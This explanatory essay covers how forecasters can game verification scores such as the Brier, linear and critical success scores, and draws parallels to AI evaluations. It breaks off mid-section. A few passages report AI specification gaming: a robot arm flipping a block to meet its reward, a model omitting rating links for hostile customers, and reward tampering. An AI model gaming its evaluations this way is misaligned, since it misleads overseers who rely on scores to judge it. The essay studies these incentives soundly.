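# How forecasters game the scores that judge them, and what this suggests about AI evaluations

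## What it means to game a forecast score

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened and summarising the comparison, usually in a number called a score. Weather services have done this since the nineteenth century. Supervisors use scores to compare staff, agencies use them to set targets, and contests use them to award prizes. A forecaster can improve a score by forecasting better, by issuing the forecast that the scoring formula favours, or by changing what gets counted. Gaming a score means improving it in either of the last two ways without forecasting any better. Developers of AI models have a related problem, because they train and select models on scored evaluations.

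### One rain forecast

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began including a probability of rain in its public forecasts across the country. This is the chance that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation will fall at a point in the forecast area, usually the official rain gauge (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*).

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. That belief is the forecaster's *judgment*. The number the forecaster issues is the *report*, which may differ from the judgment. The next day, the verifier records the outcome as 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. A *verification metric* is a number used to evaluate the forecaster, computed from reports and outcomes but not from judgments.

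The best-known metric for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster reports a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports it therefore expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead would score 0 if it rained and 1 if it didn't, for an expected score of 0.30. Whatever probability a forecaster believes, reporting any other gives a worse expected score, so the Brier score is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

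The linear score, which uses the distance between report and outcome without squaring it, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can improve the expected score from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting 100%, whereas under the squared score the best report is the honest 70%. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that unless the forecaster's judgment is exactly 50%, the linear score always favours a report of 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

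### Brier's complaint

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score with gaming in mind. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote that verification had been controversial among meteorologists for more than half a century, and that one of the strongest objections to it was that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful. A forecaster facing that conflict could ignore the verification system, or let it "do the forecasting for him" by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier thought the second option was tempting because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than what the weather will do.

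Brier wrote that a verification scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He doubted that any scheme could meet this standard in general, though some would fail much worse than others. He thought it was possible only when forecasts were stated as probabilities, and he offered his formula for that case. His worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. He added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain" separately, so his figures are double those of the version above. On that version's scale, the actual forecaster scored about 0.10. Someone who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.21, and would have scored 0.22 by saying 20% every time. Brier wrote that anyone who tried to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would soon learn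 from the score that "he is fooling nobody but himself".

Forecasters in the Bureau's short-range section tried the score for several months on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, and some criticised it at first. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding of the method or to disillusionment at discovering how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

In everyday English, his word "hedging" suggests retreating into vagueness, but in the verification literature a forecaster who believes 70% is hedging whether they report 100% or 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson apply the word to any gap between the forecast and the forecaster's true belief, and ask separately whether the forecaster benefits. For studying incentives, it is more useful to reserve the word for forecasts that differ from the forecaster's judgment *in order to* gain score or reward. *On equitable scoring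 functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) separates the traditional usage from a looser one, in which a set of forecasts shows hedging if an analyst who already has the outcomes could raise the average score by systematically relabelling forecasts from one category to another. This test can reveal a weakness in the score or a bias in the forecasts, but not whether anyone departed from their belief when they issued the forecast.

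### Consistency, quality and value

A forecast can be good in several ways. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), an essay that verification specialists still use as their starting point, distinguishes three. *Consistency* is the match between forecasters' judgments and their forecasts, *quality* is the match between forecasts and observations, and *value* is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

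A forecast's quality can easily differ from its value. An online guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, gives the example that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but nearly worthless. It also describes a computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard metrics, but it could be very helpful to the person writing the public forecast.

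Consistency can vary independently of both. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 100% is inconsistent, but will still get a perfect score on seven such days out of ten if the belief is well founded. A poorly informed forecaster who faithfully reports every belief is perfectly consistent and scores badly. In these terms, a forecaster who hedges gives up consistency for a better score on a measure of quality.

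Forecasts can also be inconsistent with a forecaster's judgment for reasons other than hedging. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy, who called the common practice of ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency". A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% but writes "rain tomorrow" is being inconsistent, even if the only reason is that the bulletin has no room for a percentage. Showing that a forecaster gamed a score therefore requires some evidence of why the forecast differed from the judgment, as well as evidence that it did.

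### Specification gaming, and why forecasting is a good place to study it

AI researchers call the wider problem specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which found a way to get what the designers had rewarded. Brier reasoned similarly when he set out to fix the score rather than the forecasters.

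A more recent definition, from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's tests, the model plays a customer service agent that must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The test measures how much more often the model leaves out the link when the customer is belligerent than when the customer is friendly. Leaving out links influences which ratings exist, even though every rating that comes in is genuine. A forecaster can similarly influence which events count toward the score.

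For a forecaster, the literal specification is the verification metric, and the intended outcome is an honest and useful forecast. Forecasting is a good setting for studying this problem because the metrics are formulas, so anyone can calculate which report has the best expected score given a forecaster's judgment, as in the rain example, without guessing at psychology. Instruments and observers record the outcomes, and there is a long history to study. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces arguments over verification back to 1884, when J. P. Finley published results from an experimental tornado forecasting programme and reported that more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. The issues in that dispute were still being debated more than a century later.

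According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s thought of scores mainly as a reward system for getting probabilities from human experts. Meteorologists later applied the same scores to computer forecasts, since the calculation doesn't depend on who or what produced the probability. The scores therefore give a person and a model the same incentive, but whether the two respond to it alike is an empirical question.

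### Grades of evidence

Showing that forecasters gamed a score is harder than showing that they could have. The weakest evidence is an *incentive proved on paper*. The calculation for the linear score, for example, proves that exaggerating improves a forecaster's expected score, but not that any forecaster ever exaggerated.

A *behaviour pattern that fits the incentive* is somewhat better evidence. For example, forecasters in an office that uses the linear score might almost never issue anything except 0% and 100%. The formula rewards these extremes, but overconfident forecasters who had never heard of it would issue the same forecasts.

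A change in behaviour after the metric changed would remove much of that ambiguity. If the office switched to the Brier score and reports of 30% and 60% appeared within weeks, overconfidence would be a poor explanation, because there is no obvious reason for it to fade just when the score changed. But the switch may have come with a training course or new computer guidance, or forecasters may have learned from the new score that they had been overconfident. A comparison with a similar office that got the same course but kept the old score would help separate these explanations.

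The strongest and rarest evidence of gaming is an admission, or a record of the forecaster's judgment to compare with the report. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in detail, but could say nothing about consistency because they had "no access to forecasters' judgments", which they said is typical. Consistency is the only one of Murphy's three qualities that is wholly within the forecaster's control, and outsiders can hardly check it. Archives keep reports and outcomes because the metrics are computed from them. Judgments aren't needed for any metric, and a forecaster who reported a different number from the one they believed has little reason to record the original.

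One way to get around this problem is to ask the forecasters. In 1972, Murphy and Winkler sent National Weather Service forecasters a questionnaire about how their judgments related to their official rain probabilities and what caused any differences (*Probability Forecasts*, 1974). Of 1,015 questionnaires, 689 came back. About half of the forecasters said they were affected by their impressions of how the public would read the number. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no as a result, and others moved theirs towards the long-run average for the place and season. This is direct testimony that reports and judgments differ, though these forecasters were responding to their audience and not to the score. An analysis of pooled data could miss much of this, since shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in an average.

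### Four things that look alike

Suppose an auditor finds a forecaster's file full of reports that seem too high. The forecaster may have *hedged*, issuing higher numbers than they believed because those scored better. But there could be other explanations.

The forecaster may have made *honest errors*. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts whose stated probabilities did not match how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He did not suggest that the forecaster had misreported his beliefs. Experienced forecasters can also misunderstand what a probability refers to. In an experiment in St. Louis, Murphy and Winkler had 14 forecasters give the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The chance for the whole area cannot be lower than the chance at any one gauge, but the forecasters made it lower on 59 of 770 occasions.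 Murphy and Winkler attributed this to misconceptions about the probabilities, and it is hard to see what anyone could have gained by it. Errors like these call for feedback and training, and a new score would not fix them unless forecasters learned from it.

High reports may also be a legitimate response to users' needs. According to the working group's guide, deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when missing it is very costly, as with fog at airports. To use invented numbers, if an unforecast fog costs an airport ten times as much as a needless warning, warning saves money on average whenever the chance of fog is above about 9%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% and issues a warning is then serving the airport well, even though four out of five such warnings will prove false. The forecaster still believes the chance is 20% but has chosen a low warning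 threshold, meaning the strength of evidence at which to warn.

The same low threshold also raises the share of fogs that the forecaster warned of, and an office may be using that share as its metric. A reader therefore can't tell service from gaming from the file alone. The difference is whether the forecaster chose the threshold to suit the users' losses or to raise the score, and it helps if the forecaster has told the users where the threshold lies. Announcing a 60% chance of fog while believing 20% is different, because it deprives every other user of the forecaster's true judgment, even though it may lead the airport to the right precaution.

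Finally, someone may have *manipulated the outcome record*. In this case the forecaster's report can match their judgment exactly, but the recorded outcome is false. Suppose a forecaster reports a 0% chance of rain and also reads the gauge. If the gauge shows 0.01 inch and the forecaster logs it as a trace, too little to count, the day's Brier score goes from the worst possible to perfect. Krakovna and colleagues describe a counterpart in AI, which they call reward tampering: a system interferes with the objective as it physically exists in the world, for instance by setting its own reward signal to a high value. A wrong entry does not prove tampering, since observations contain measurement and sampling errors, and a later correction to the record may be proper. A second gauge or an independent observer can often settle the matter, whereas no one can check a judgment that was never recorded.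 A better scoring rule would not help, because every scoring rule takes the recorded outcome as given.

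## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and on what conditions

The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to report anything but their own judgment, and a little algebra proves this for every belief at once. Let *p* be the probability of rain that a forecaster believes and *r* the probability that the forecaster reports. The forecaster expects rain with probability *p*, which would bring a score of (1 − *r*)², and a dry day with probability 1 − *p*, which would bring *r*². Averaging the two and rearranging gives

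expected score = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the belief, so the report can't change it. The term before it is a square, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only one that gives the best expected score. Small departures from honesty raise the expected score only slightly. For a belief of 70%, a report of 80% adds 0.01, while a report of 100% adds 0.09.

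The same exercise shows why absolute error, the linear score, pushes reports to 0% or 100%. Its expected value is *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*), which is a straight line in *r* and so has no low point in the middle.

### Other proper rules

The best-known alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster reported for the actual outcome. A report of 70% scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't, and lower is again better. The slope of the expected score is −*p*/*r* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* = *p*, so this score is strictly proper too.

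The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most near certainty. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a logarithmic score of 0.61 from reporting 70%, 1.39 from reporting 99%, and an infinitely bad score from reporting 100%. The expected Brier scores for the same reports are 0.21, 0.29 and 0.30.

With more than two possible outcomes, proper scores can also rank forecasters differently. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, points out that the logarithmic score is then the only proper one that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a version, also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. Bickel rescored five years of Stanford exams in which students had assigned probabilities to four possible answers. On every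 question, the quadratic rule would have given some students a lower score than classmates who had put less probability on the right answer. Students maximize their expected score under either rule by reporting their true beliefs, but they could reasonably find the quadratic rule unfair.

There are infinitely many proper rules, and a single recipe produces them all. The recipe is easiest to follow with a score for which higher is better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. A report of 70% then earns 0.51 on a dry day and 0.91 on a wet one. Plotted against the forecaster's belief, the expected score from that report is a straight line, rising from 0.51 at a belief of 0% to 0.91 at a belief of 100%. Every other report has its own line. The upper edge of all these lines shows the best expected score at each belief, and it is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. The rule is proper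 if the line for each report touches this edge at the belief equal to the report.

A designer can also work backwards by drawing any convex curve, taking the tangent at each belief, and reading the scores for the two outcomes off the tangent's ends. If the curve has no corners and no straight stretches, each belief has its own tangent and the rule is strictly proper. For the Brier score, the curve is the parabola 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at 50%. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) credits this characterisation to McCarthy in 1956. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proves a version that covers forecasts of quantities such as temperature as well as yes-or-no events.

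In all of this, the expected score is the one that the forecaster expects, so the guarantee holds for badly informed forecasters too.

### What the proof takes for granted

The algebra assumes a forecaster who wants the best expected score and can change only *r*. It applies only to reports of probabilities, so its guarantee doesn't cover an office that issues yes-or-no warnings (see "Storm warnings judged by hits and false alarms"). Even for probabilities, the guarantee depends on several conditions about how scores are turned into rewards and how the questions and outcomes arise.

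| Condition | How it can fail | Where it is tested |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is linear in the score | Forecasters dislike risk, or one bad miss costs a job | This section, below |
| The forecaster has no other stake in the report | The public blames forecasters for missed storms more than for false alarms | Forecasts shaded for an audience or a reputation |
| Each forecaster's reward depends on their own score | Only the top of a ranking wins a prize | Contests that reward the top places |
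| The set of questions is fixed | Forecasters skip the hard ones | Improper scores built from proper parts |
| Every forecast counts, with a weight set in advance | The weight depends on the report or the outcome | Improper scores built from proper parts |
| Someone independent records the outcome | The forecaster also reads the gauge | Changing the record that the forecast is checked against |
| The forecast has no influence on the event | A warning leads people to prevent what it predicted | Forecasts that change what they predict |

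The fixed set of questions matters because even an honest forecaster expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 on a question at 50% and less than 0.05 on a question at 5%. A forecaster who can choose questions can therefore improve the average by picking easy ones and answering them all honestly. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives a hypothetical case of two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first one's patients had the disease 10% of the time, and the second's 45%. Giving every patient the group's disease rate as a forecast would have scored 0.09 for the first group and about 0.25 for the second, so only the second diagnostician did better than this simple method, despite having the worse score.

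Weights that depend on the outcome are more harmful because they change which report gets the best expected score. Suppose a newspaper looks up a forecaster's probabilities only after a flood. Dry years then have a weight of zero, so a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is *p* and reports *r* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *r*)². Reporting 100% minimises this score whatever the forecaster believes, even though the newspaper applies the Brier score correctly to every forecast it checks.

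A personal stake in the outcome can distort a forecaster's report even when nobody reads it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that ordinary scoring rules implicitly assume the forecaster is indifferent to risk and values a payment equally whatever happens. A forecaster whose business suffers in wet weather may need the money more on a rainy day. If a payment is worth twice as much to them when it rains, their best report doubles the odds they believe, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% should report 67%.

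### Colin's complaint about the computer guidance

The US National Weather Service compares its forecasters with Model Output Statistics (MOS), a system that turns the output of computer weather models into local forecasts, including a probability of rain. Leslie Colin, of the Service's office in Boise, Idaho, argued in *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages "Hedging", and a Possible Remedy* (2002) that this comparison encouraged forecasters to hedge, because hedging could make them look more valuable relative to MOS while worsening their own scores.

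Colin scales the Brier score from 0 to 100 points. When MOS says 50%, it scores 25 whether or not it rains. A forecaster who says 0% beats MOS by 25 points on a dry day but loses to it by 75 on a wet one. Colin concludes that forecasting 0% or 100% here would be foolish, even for someone who strongly felt it was right, and predicts that forecasters will learn to forecast somewhere between MOS and their true beliefs.

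The imbalance between 25 and 75 doesn't reward hedging. MOS has already issued its number, so its score now depends only on the outcome. In Gneiting and Raftery's theory, adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome leaves a proper score proper. If *m* is the MOS probability and all three probabilities are in percent, the forecaster's expected margin over MOS is [(*m* − *p*)² − (*r* − *p*)²]/100 points, which is again largest at *r* = *p*.

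The following table is for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 10% when the MOS forecast is 50%. The last column shows the expected reward under Colin's proposed remedy.

| Report | Margin over MOS if dry | Margin over MOS if wet | Expected margin | Expected reward under Colin's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +25 | −75 | 15 | 20 |
| 10% (honest) | +24 | −56 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 30% | +16 | −24 | 12 | 3.2 |
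| 50% (copying MOS) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This forecaster loses 4 points on average by hedging towards MOS, from 10% to 30%. A forecaster who is certain that it will stay dry should report 0% and expects to gain the full 25 points. The possible 75-point loss deters only people who think it might rain, and they shouldn't report 0%. On any given set of forecasts, the margin is MOS's score minus the forecaster's, so a hedge that worsens the forecaster's score worsens the margin by the same amount. The claim in Colin's abstract that a hedge can raise the margin while worsening the forecaster's own score is therefore wrong.

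Colin's second example seems more damaging. In one case, MOS gives a 30% chance of rain and forecaster A gives 10%. In another, MOS gives 50% and forecaster B gives 40%. It stays dry both times. A made the better forecast, scoring 1 point to B's 16, but B beats MOS by 9 points and A by only 8. Colin thinks this is "almost certainly not the intended message" of the comparison.

The reversal comes from looking only at dry days. If both forecasters' beliefs are well founded, it will rain on 10% of days like A's, and on those rainy days A will lose to MOS by 32 points. It will rain on 40% of days like B's, and B will lose by 11 on those. Averaged over wet and dry days, A beats MOS by 4 points and B beats it by 1, which is the order Colin wanted. The example does show that a margin from a few days is a poor way to rank people who faced different guidance. Gneiting and Raftery point out more generally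 that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations.

Colin's remedy is to square the forecaster's departure from MOS, then add the result if the departure was in the right direction and subtract it if not. Gains and losses of the same size then count equally. This gives A 4 points and B 1 in the dry cases, but it is improper. A forecaster who believes 10% when MOS gives 50% expects 12.8 points for reporting 10% and 20 for reporting 0%, because with a 90% chance of being on the right side, every further step away from MOS raises the expected score. The remedy can even reward a move in the wrong direction. If MOS gives 30% and the forecaster believes 40%, the honest report loses 0.2 points on average, while a report of 0% gains 1.8. As with absolute error, the best report depends only on which side of 50% the belief is on. The remedy removes the heavier penalty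 for bold mistakes, which had kept forecasters with doubts from expecting to gain by being bold.

Some rewards would make Colin's complaint true. Suppose a supervisor looks at the margins but gives each point lost to MOS three times the weight of a point gained. The forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 10% now does best by reporting 25%, for an expected reward of 7.5 instead of 4.8 for the honest report. Tripling the weight of losses has the same effect as tripling the odds of rain. Or suppose the office counts only the days on which each forecaster beat MOS. With MOS at 50%, a report of 49% wins on every dry day, just as 10% does, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving further from MOS.

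Colin's examples are all invented, and the paper contains no record of what forecasters believed or issued. Forecasters in Boise may well have stayed close to MOS, but a forecaster who respects the guidance should move their judgment towards it, so an honest report would also be close to it. If they were hedging, subtracting one Brier score from another was not the reason. The more likely reasons are what supervisors did with the result and what forecasters thought supervisors would do.

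### Forecasters who dislike risk

Many people weigh losses of money more heavily than gains, even when no supervisor makes losses count for more. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²], where *r* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The honest report of 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 75.

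Milder risk aversion shifts the report less. If the analyst values each payment at its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good, the best report is about 69%.

Bickel reports that Winkler and Murphy had worked out by 1970, in a paper on nonlinear utility and the probability score, how attitudes to risk change reports under the quadratic rule. Risk-averse people move their reports towards an even split among the outcomes, and risk-seeking people move theirs towards 0 or 1. A year later they calculated that a forecaster with one particular attitude to risk who thinks an outcome is 90% likely should report about 64%.

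A forecaster whose reward is the margin over MOS has a different safe option, which is to copy MOS and guarantee a margin of zero. A risk-averse forecaster therefore shifts the report towards MOS, whatever MOS predicts. Colin described this hedging, and it would occur even if the supervisor treated gains and losses alike.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. Bickel scaled the scores so that a perfect forecast earned 1 point and an even split earned 0, and calculated the best reports for forecasters with different risk tolerances. With a tolerance of 1 point, the best report could differ from the forecaster's belief by about 20 percentage points. With a tolerance of 10 points, the gap stayed below 4 percentage points. A large bonus that depends on one forecast could therefore distort reports badly, but a daily score with little effect on salary probably won't. Bickel also found that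 the logarithmic score usually produced the smallest distortion of the three rules he compared, despite its unlimited penalty for confident mistakes.

Designers can correct for risk aversion if they know the forecaster's attitude to risk. For the analyst who values money at its square root, the investor can pay the square of a proper score, and the analyst will then value the payment at the score itself. But designers rarely know the forecaster's attitude to risk. Hossain and Okui's method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* works without this knowledge by rewarding accuracy with a better chance of winning a prize. The forecaster wins the larger of two fixed prizes if their error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and the smaller prize otherwise. If their squared error is 0.09 and the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they have a 91% chance of the larger prize. With only two possible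 prizes, anyone who prefers the larger one wants the best chance of winning it, however they feel about risk.

This method performed poorly in the laboratory. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that when participants had clear information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40% and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers describing the incentives. In the version published in 2022, Danz and colleagues also had people choose directly among the incentives, and most did not choose the one that was best for them in theory. The false reports tended towards the centre, as they would if participants were risk-averse, though the method was supposed to make risk aversion irrelevant. Danz and colleagues attribute the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives.

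Their result shows that proving a scoring rule is proper doesn't establish how people will behave under it. It is weaker evidence about professional forecasters, who may see their scores over hundreds of forecasts and have time to learn what the formula rewards. It also suggests that hedging is hard to detect from a file of forecasts alone. Reported probabilities that cluster near 50% might come from risk aversion, from a misunderstanding of the rule, or from a feeling of knowing little about the question. Yates found that people tended to say 50% when they felt this way, and that the feeling had little to do with how accurate their forecasts were.

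### Why a proper score favours some guessers over others

Verification specialists have often wanted scores to be equitable as well as proper. A score is equitable if all unskilled forecasts of a certain kind have the same expected score. Always forecasting a 20% chance of rain and always forecasting 60% are both useless for telling wet days from dry ones, so it seems odd for one to score better than the other.

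The Brier score is not equitable, because it gives different constant forecasts different scores. In Brier's own example, with rain on three occasions out of ten, a constant 20% scored 0.22, and a constant 60% would have scored 0.30. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no adjustment can make the score equitable and keep it proper. Let *L*₁(*r*) be the penalty for reporting *r* when the event happens, and *L*₀(*r*) the penalty when it doesn't. A forecaster with belief *p* expects a penalty of (1 − *p*)*L*₀(*r*) + *pL*₁(*r*). For an honest report to minimize this penalty, the slope of the expression must be zero at *r* = *p*, so the ratio of the slopes of *L*₀ and *L*₁ at that point must be −*p*/(1 − *p*). Since this has to hold for every belief, the ratio must change as the report changes.

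Let *b* be the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event. Equitability requires (1 − *b*)*L*₀(*r*) + *bL*₁(*r*) to be the same for every constant report. The ratio of the slopes must then be −*b*/(1 − *b*) for all reports, which contradicts the earlier result that the ratio varies with *r*.

Under a strictly proper score, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who knows only the base rate believes 30% every day, so reporting a constant 60% must give them a worse expected score than reporting 30%.

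Jolliffe and Stephenson's proof applies to scores that average a separate penalty for each forecast, where the penalty varies smoothly with the reported probability. It leaves out many skill scores, which divide a forecaster's score by that of a reference forecast and often compute the reference from the same outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that propriety and equitability conflict for those scores too. They regard propriety as the more fundamental requirement and equitability as largely irrelevant for probability forecasts.

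One argument for equitability is that without it, forecasters can game the score in a different way. Jolliffe's slides *Playing the score* suggest that forecasters who know they have little skill may do better to issue an unskilled forecast with a good expected score. Under a proper score this is hardly gaming, because forecasters who realise that their hunches are worthless should believe the base rate, and are being honest when they report it. Yates adds that knowing the base rate is itself an achievement. A banker who gives every personal loan the same chance of default will probably pick a much better number than a layperson would, and it is reasonable for the score to reflect that.

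The lack of equitability makes it harder to say what counts as skill, because the same forecasts can beat randomly chosen probabilities and lose to a constant forecast of the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson credit a forecaster with skill only if the forecaster's predictions beat the best unskilled forecast.

### Honest reports and hard work

A forecaster can be honest without making much effort, and a proper score may give them little reason to work harder. Bröcker proves that if two forecasters' probabilities are both reliable, the better-informed forecaster never has a worse expected score, but the improvement can be tiny.

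Suppose a company pays a forecaster 100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²] dollars, where *r* is the reported probability of rain and *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Without any work, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 50% and expects $75. An hour of studying the charts would move that belief to either 40% or 60% and raise the expected payment to $76. A forecaster who values an hour at more than $1 will skip the charts and honestly report 50%.

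A different proper rule would pay ten times as much for the same hour. The company could pay $100 if the report was on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. The forecaster would then expect $50 without the work and $60 with it. Li and colleagues show that when payments have an upper and a lower limit, the rule that best rewards a single decision to do research is a step rule like this one, with the step at the forecaster's starting belief, and that the quadratic rule can be arbitrarily far from the best. If the research would move the belief by only one percentage point, the quadratic rule pays one cent and the step rule pays a dollar. Liu and Saona find that a step at the starting belief is also best for a risk-averse forecaster, with the payments adjusted for the risk aversion.

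The step rule is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% has no reason to say 40%, but will earn as much by saying 99% as by saying 60%. The company learns which side of 50% the forecaster is on but can't rely on the exact number. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small share of a strictly proper rule restores the incentive to be exact. A payment based 90% on the step rule and 10% on the quadratic rule would still offer $9.10 for the hour with the charts. The step rule also gives every constant forecast the same $50 when it rains on half of all days, so it is equitable at that base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson's proof doesn't apply to it because its payments jump instead of changing smoothly.

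The company has to know what the forecaster would believe without doing any work to put the step in the right place. When it doesn't, Li and colleagues find that the quadratic rule does reasonably well, within a constant factor of the best rule the company could choose without knowing. Strictly proper rules also differ in how much evidence they lead a forecaster to gather. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents work by Neyman and colleagues on an expert who must forecast a biased coin and can first pay to flip it as many times as they like. The expert reports honestly under every proper rule, but the choice of rule affects how many flips are worth buying, and so how far the honest forecast is likely to be from the truth.

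## Storm warnings judged by hits and false alarms

A proper scoring rule needs a probability, and a tornado warning doesn't give one. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a tornado is 20% may issue the same warning as one who thinks it is 60%. Each forecaster chooses a threshold, which is how high the probability must be before they issue a warning. The usual scores for yes-or-no forecasts each reward a particular threshold, which may not be the best one for the people in the storm's path.

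### Four counts and the scores built from them

A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways. If the forecaster predicts an event, the result is a *hit* when it happens and a *false alarm* when it doesn't. If the forecaster doesn't predict it, the result is a *miss* when it happens and a *correct negative* when it doesn't. Verifiers put the four counts in a two-by-two table and compute scores from them:

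- Percent correct is the share of all forecasts that were hits or correct negatives.
- The probability of detection (POD) is hits divided by hits plus misses, or the share of events that the forecaster predicted.
- The false alarm ratio (FAR) is false alarms divided by hits plus false alarms, or the share of "yes" forecasts that proved wrong.
- The critical success index (CSI) is hits divided by hits, misses and false alarms together. It ignores correct negatives.

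The next table applies these scores to three sets of forecasts. The first is an invented year of rain forecasts from the online guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. The second is J. P. Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, and the third is the record Finley would have had if he had never forecast a tornado.

| | Rain example | Finley, 1884 | Never forecasting a tornado |
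|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 82 | 28 | 0 |
| Misses | 23 | 23 | 51 |
| False alarms | 38 | 72 | 0 |
| Correct negatives | 222 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Percent correct | 83% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| POD | 78% | 55% | 0% |
| FAR | 32% | 72% | undefined |
| CSI | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0 |

Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but someone who knew nothing about tornadoes could have been right 98.2% of the time by always saying no. Almost all of Finley's correct forecasts were that there would be no tornado, which is easy to get right when tornadoes are rare. A forecaster maximises percent correct by saying "yes" only when the chance of the event is above 50%, and the evidence for a tornado is seldom that strong.

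There is no sign that Finley acted on this incentive. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, which lowered the score he published. A forecaster trying to maximise percent correct would have issued far fewer of those forecasts.

A forecaster can raise POD to 100% by warning every time, and can usually lower FAR by warning only in the surest cases. The working group's guide therefore recommends reading the two scores together.

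The CSI penalises both misses and false alarms, but it also favours issuing warnings above a particular probability. Its denominator is the number of events plus the number of false alarms. Over many forecasts, one more warning with a probability *p* of proving right adds an average of *p* to the hits and 1 − *p* to the denominator, so it raises the CSI only if *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds the current CSI. The chance must therefore be above about 19% at Finley's CSI of 0.23, and above about 36% at the rain forecaster's 0.57.

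Under this score, a more skilful forecaster therefore needs stronger evidence to justify a warning, even if the public's losses are the same. The airport in the earlier example lost ten times as much from an unforecast fog as from a needless warning, so it needed a warning whenever the chance of fog was above about 9%. A forecaster trying to maximise any of these scores would use that threshold only by accident.

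### Skill and the warning threshold

Signal detection theory separates forecasters' ability to tell which storms will produce tornadoes from their readiness to warn. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, imagine a single scale for the weight of evidence that a storm will produce a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. Wherever forecasters set the threshold for warning, they will therefore miss some tornadoes with weak evidence and warn of some storms that looked dangerous but produced no tornado.

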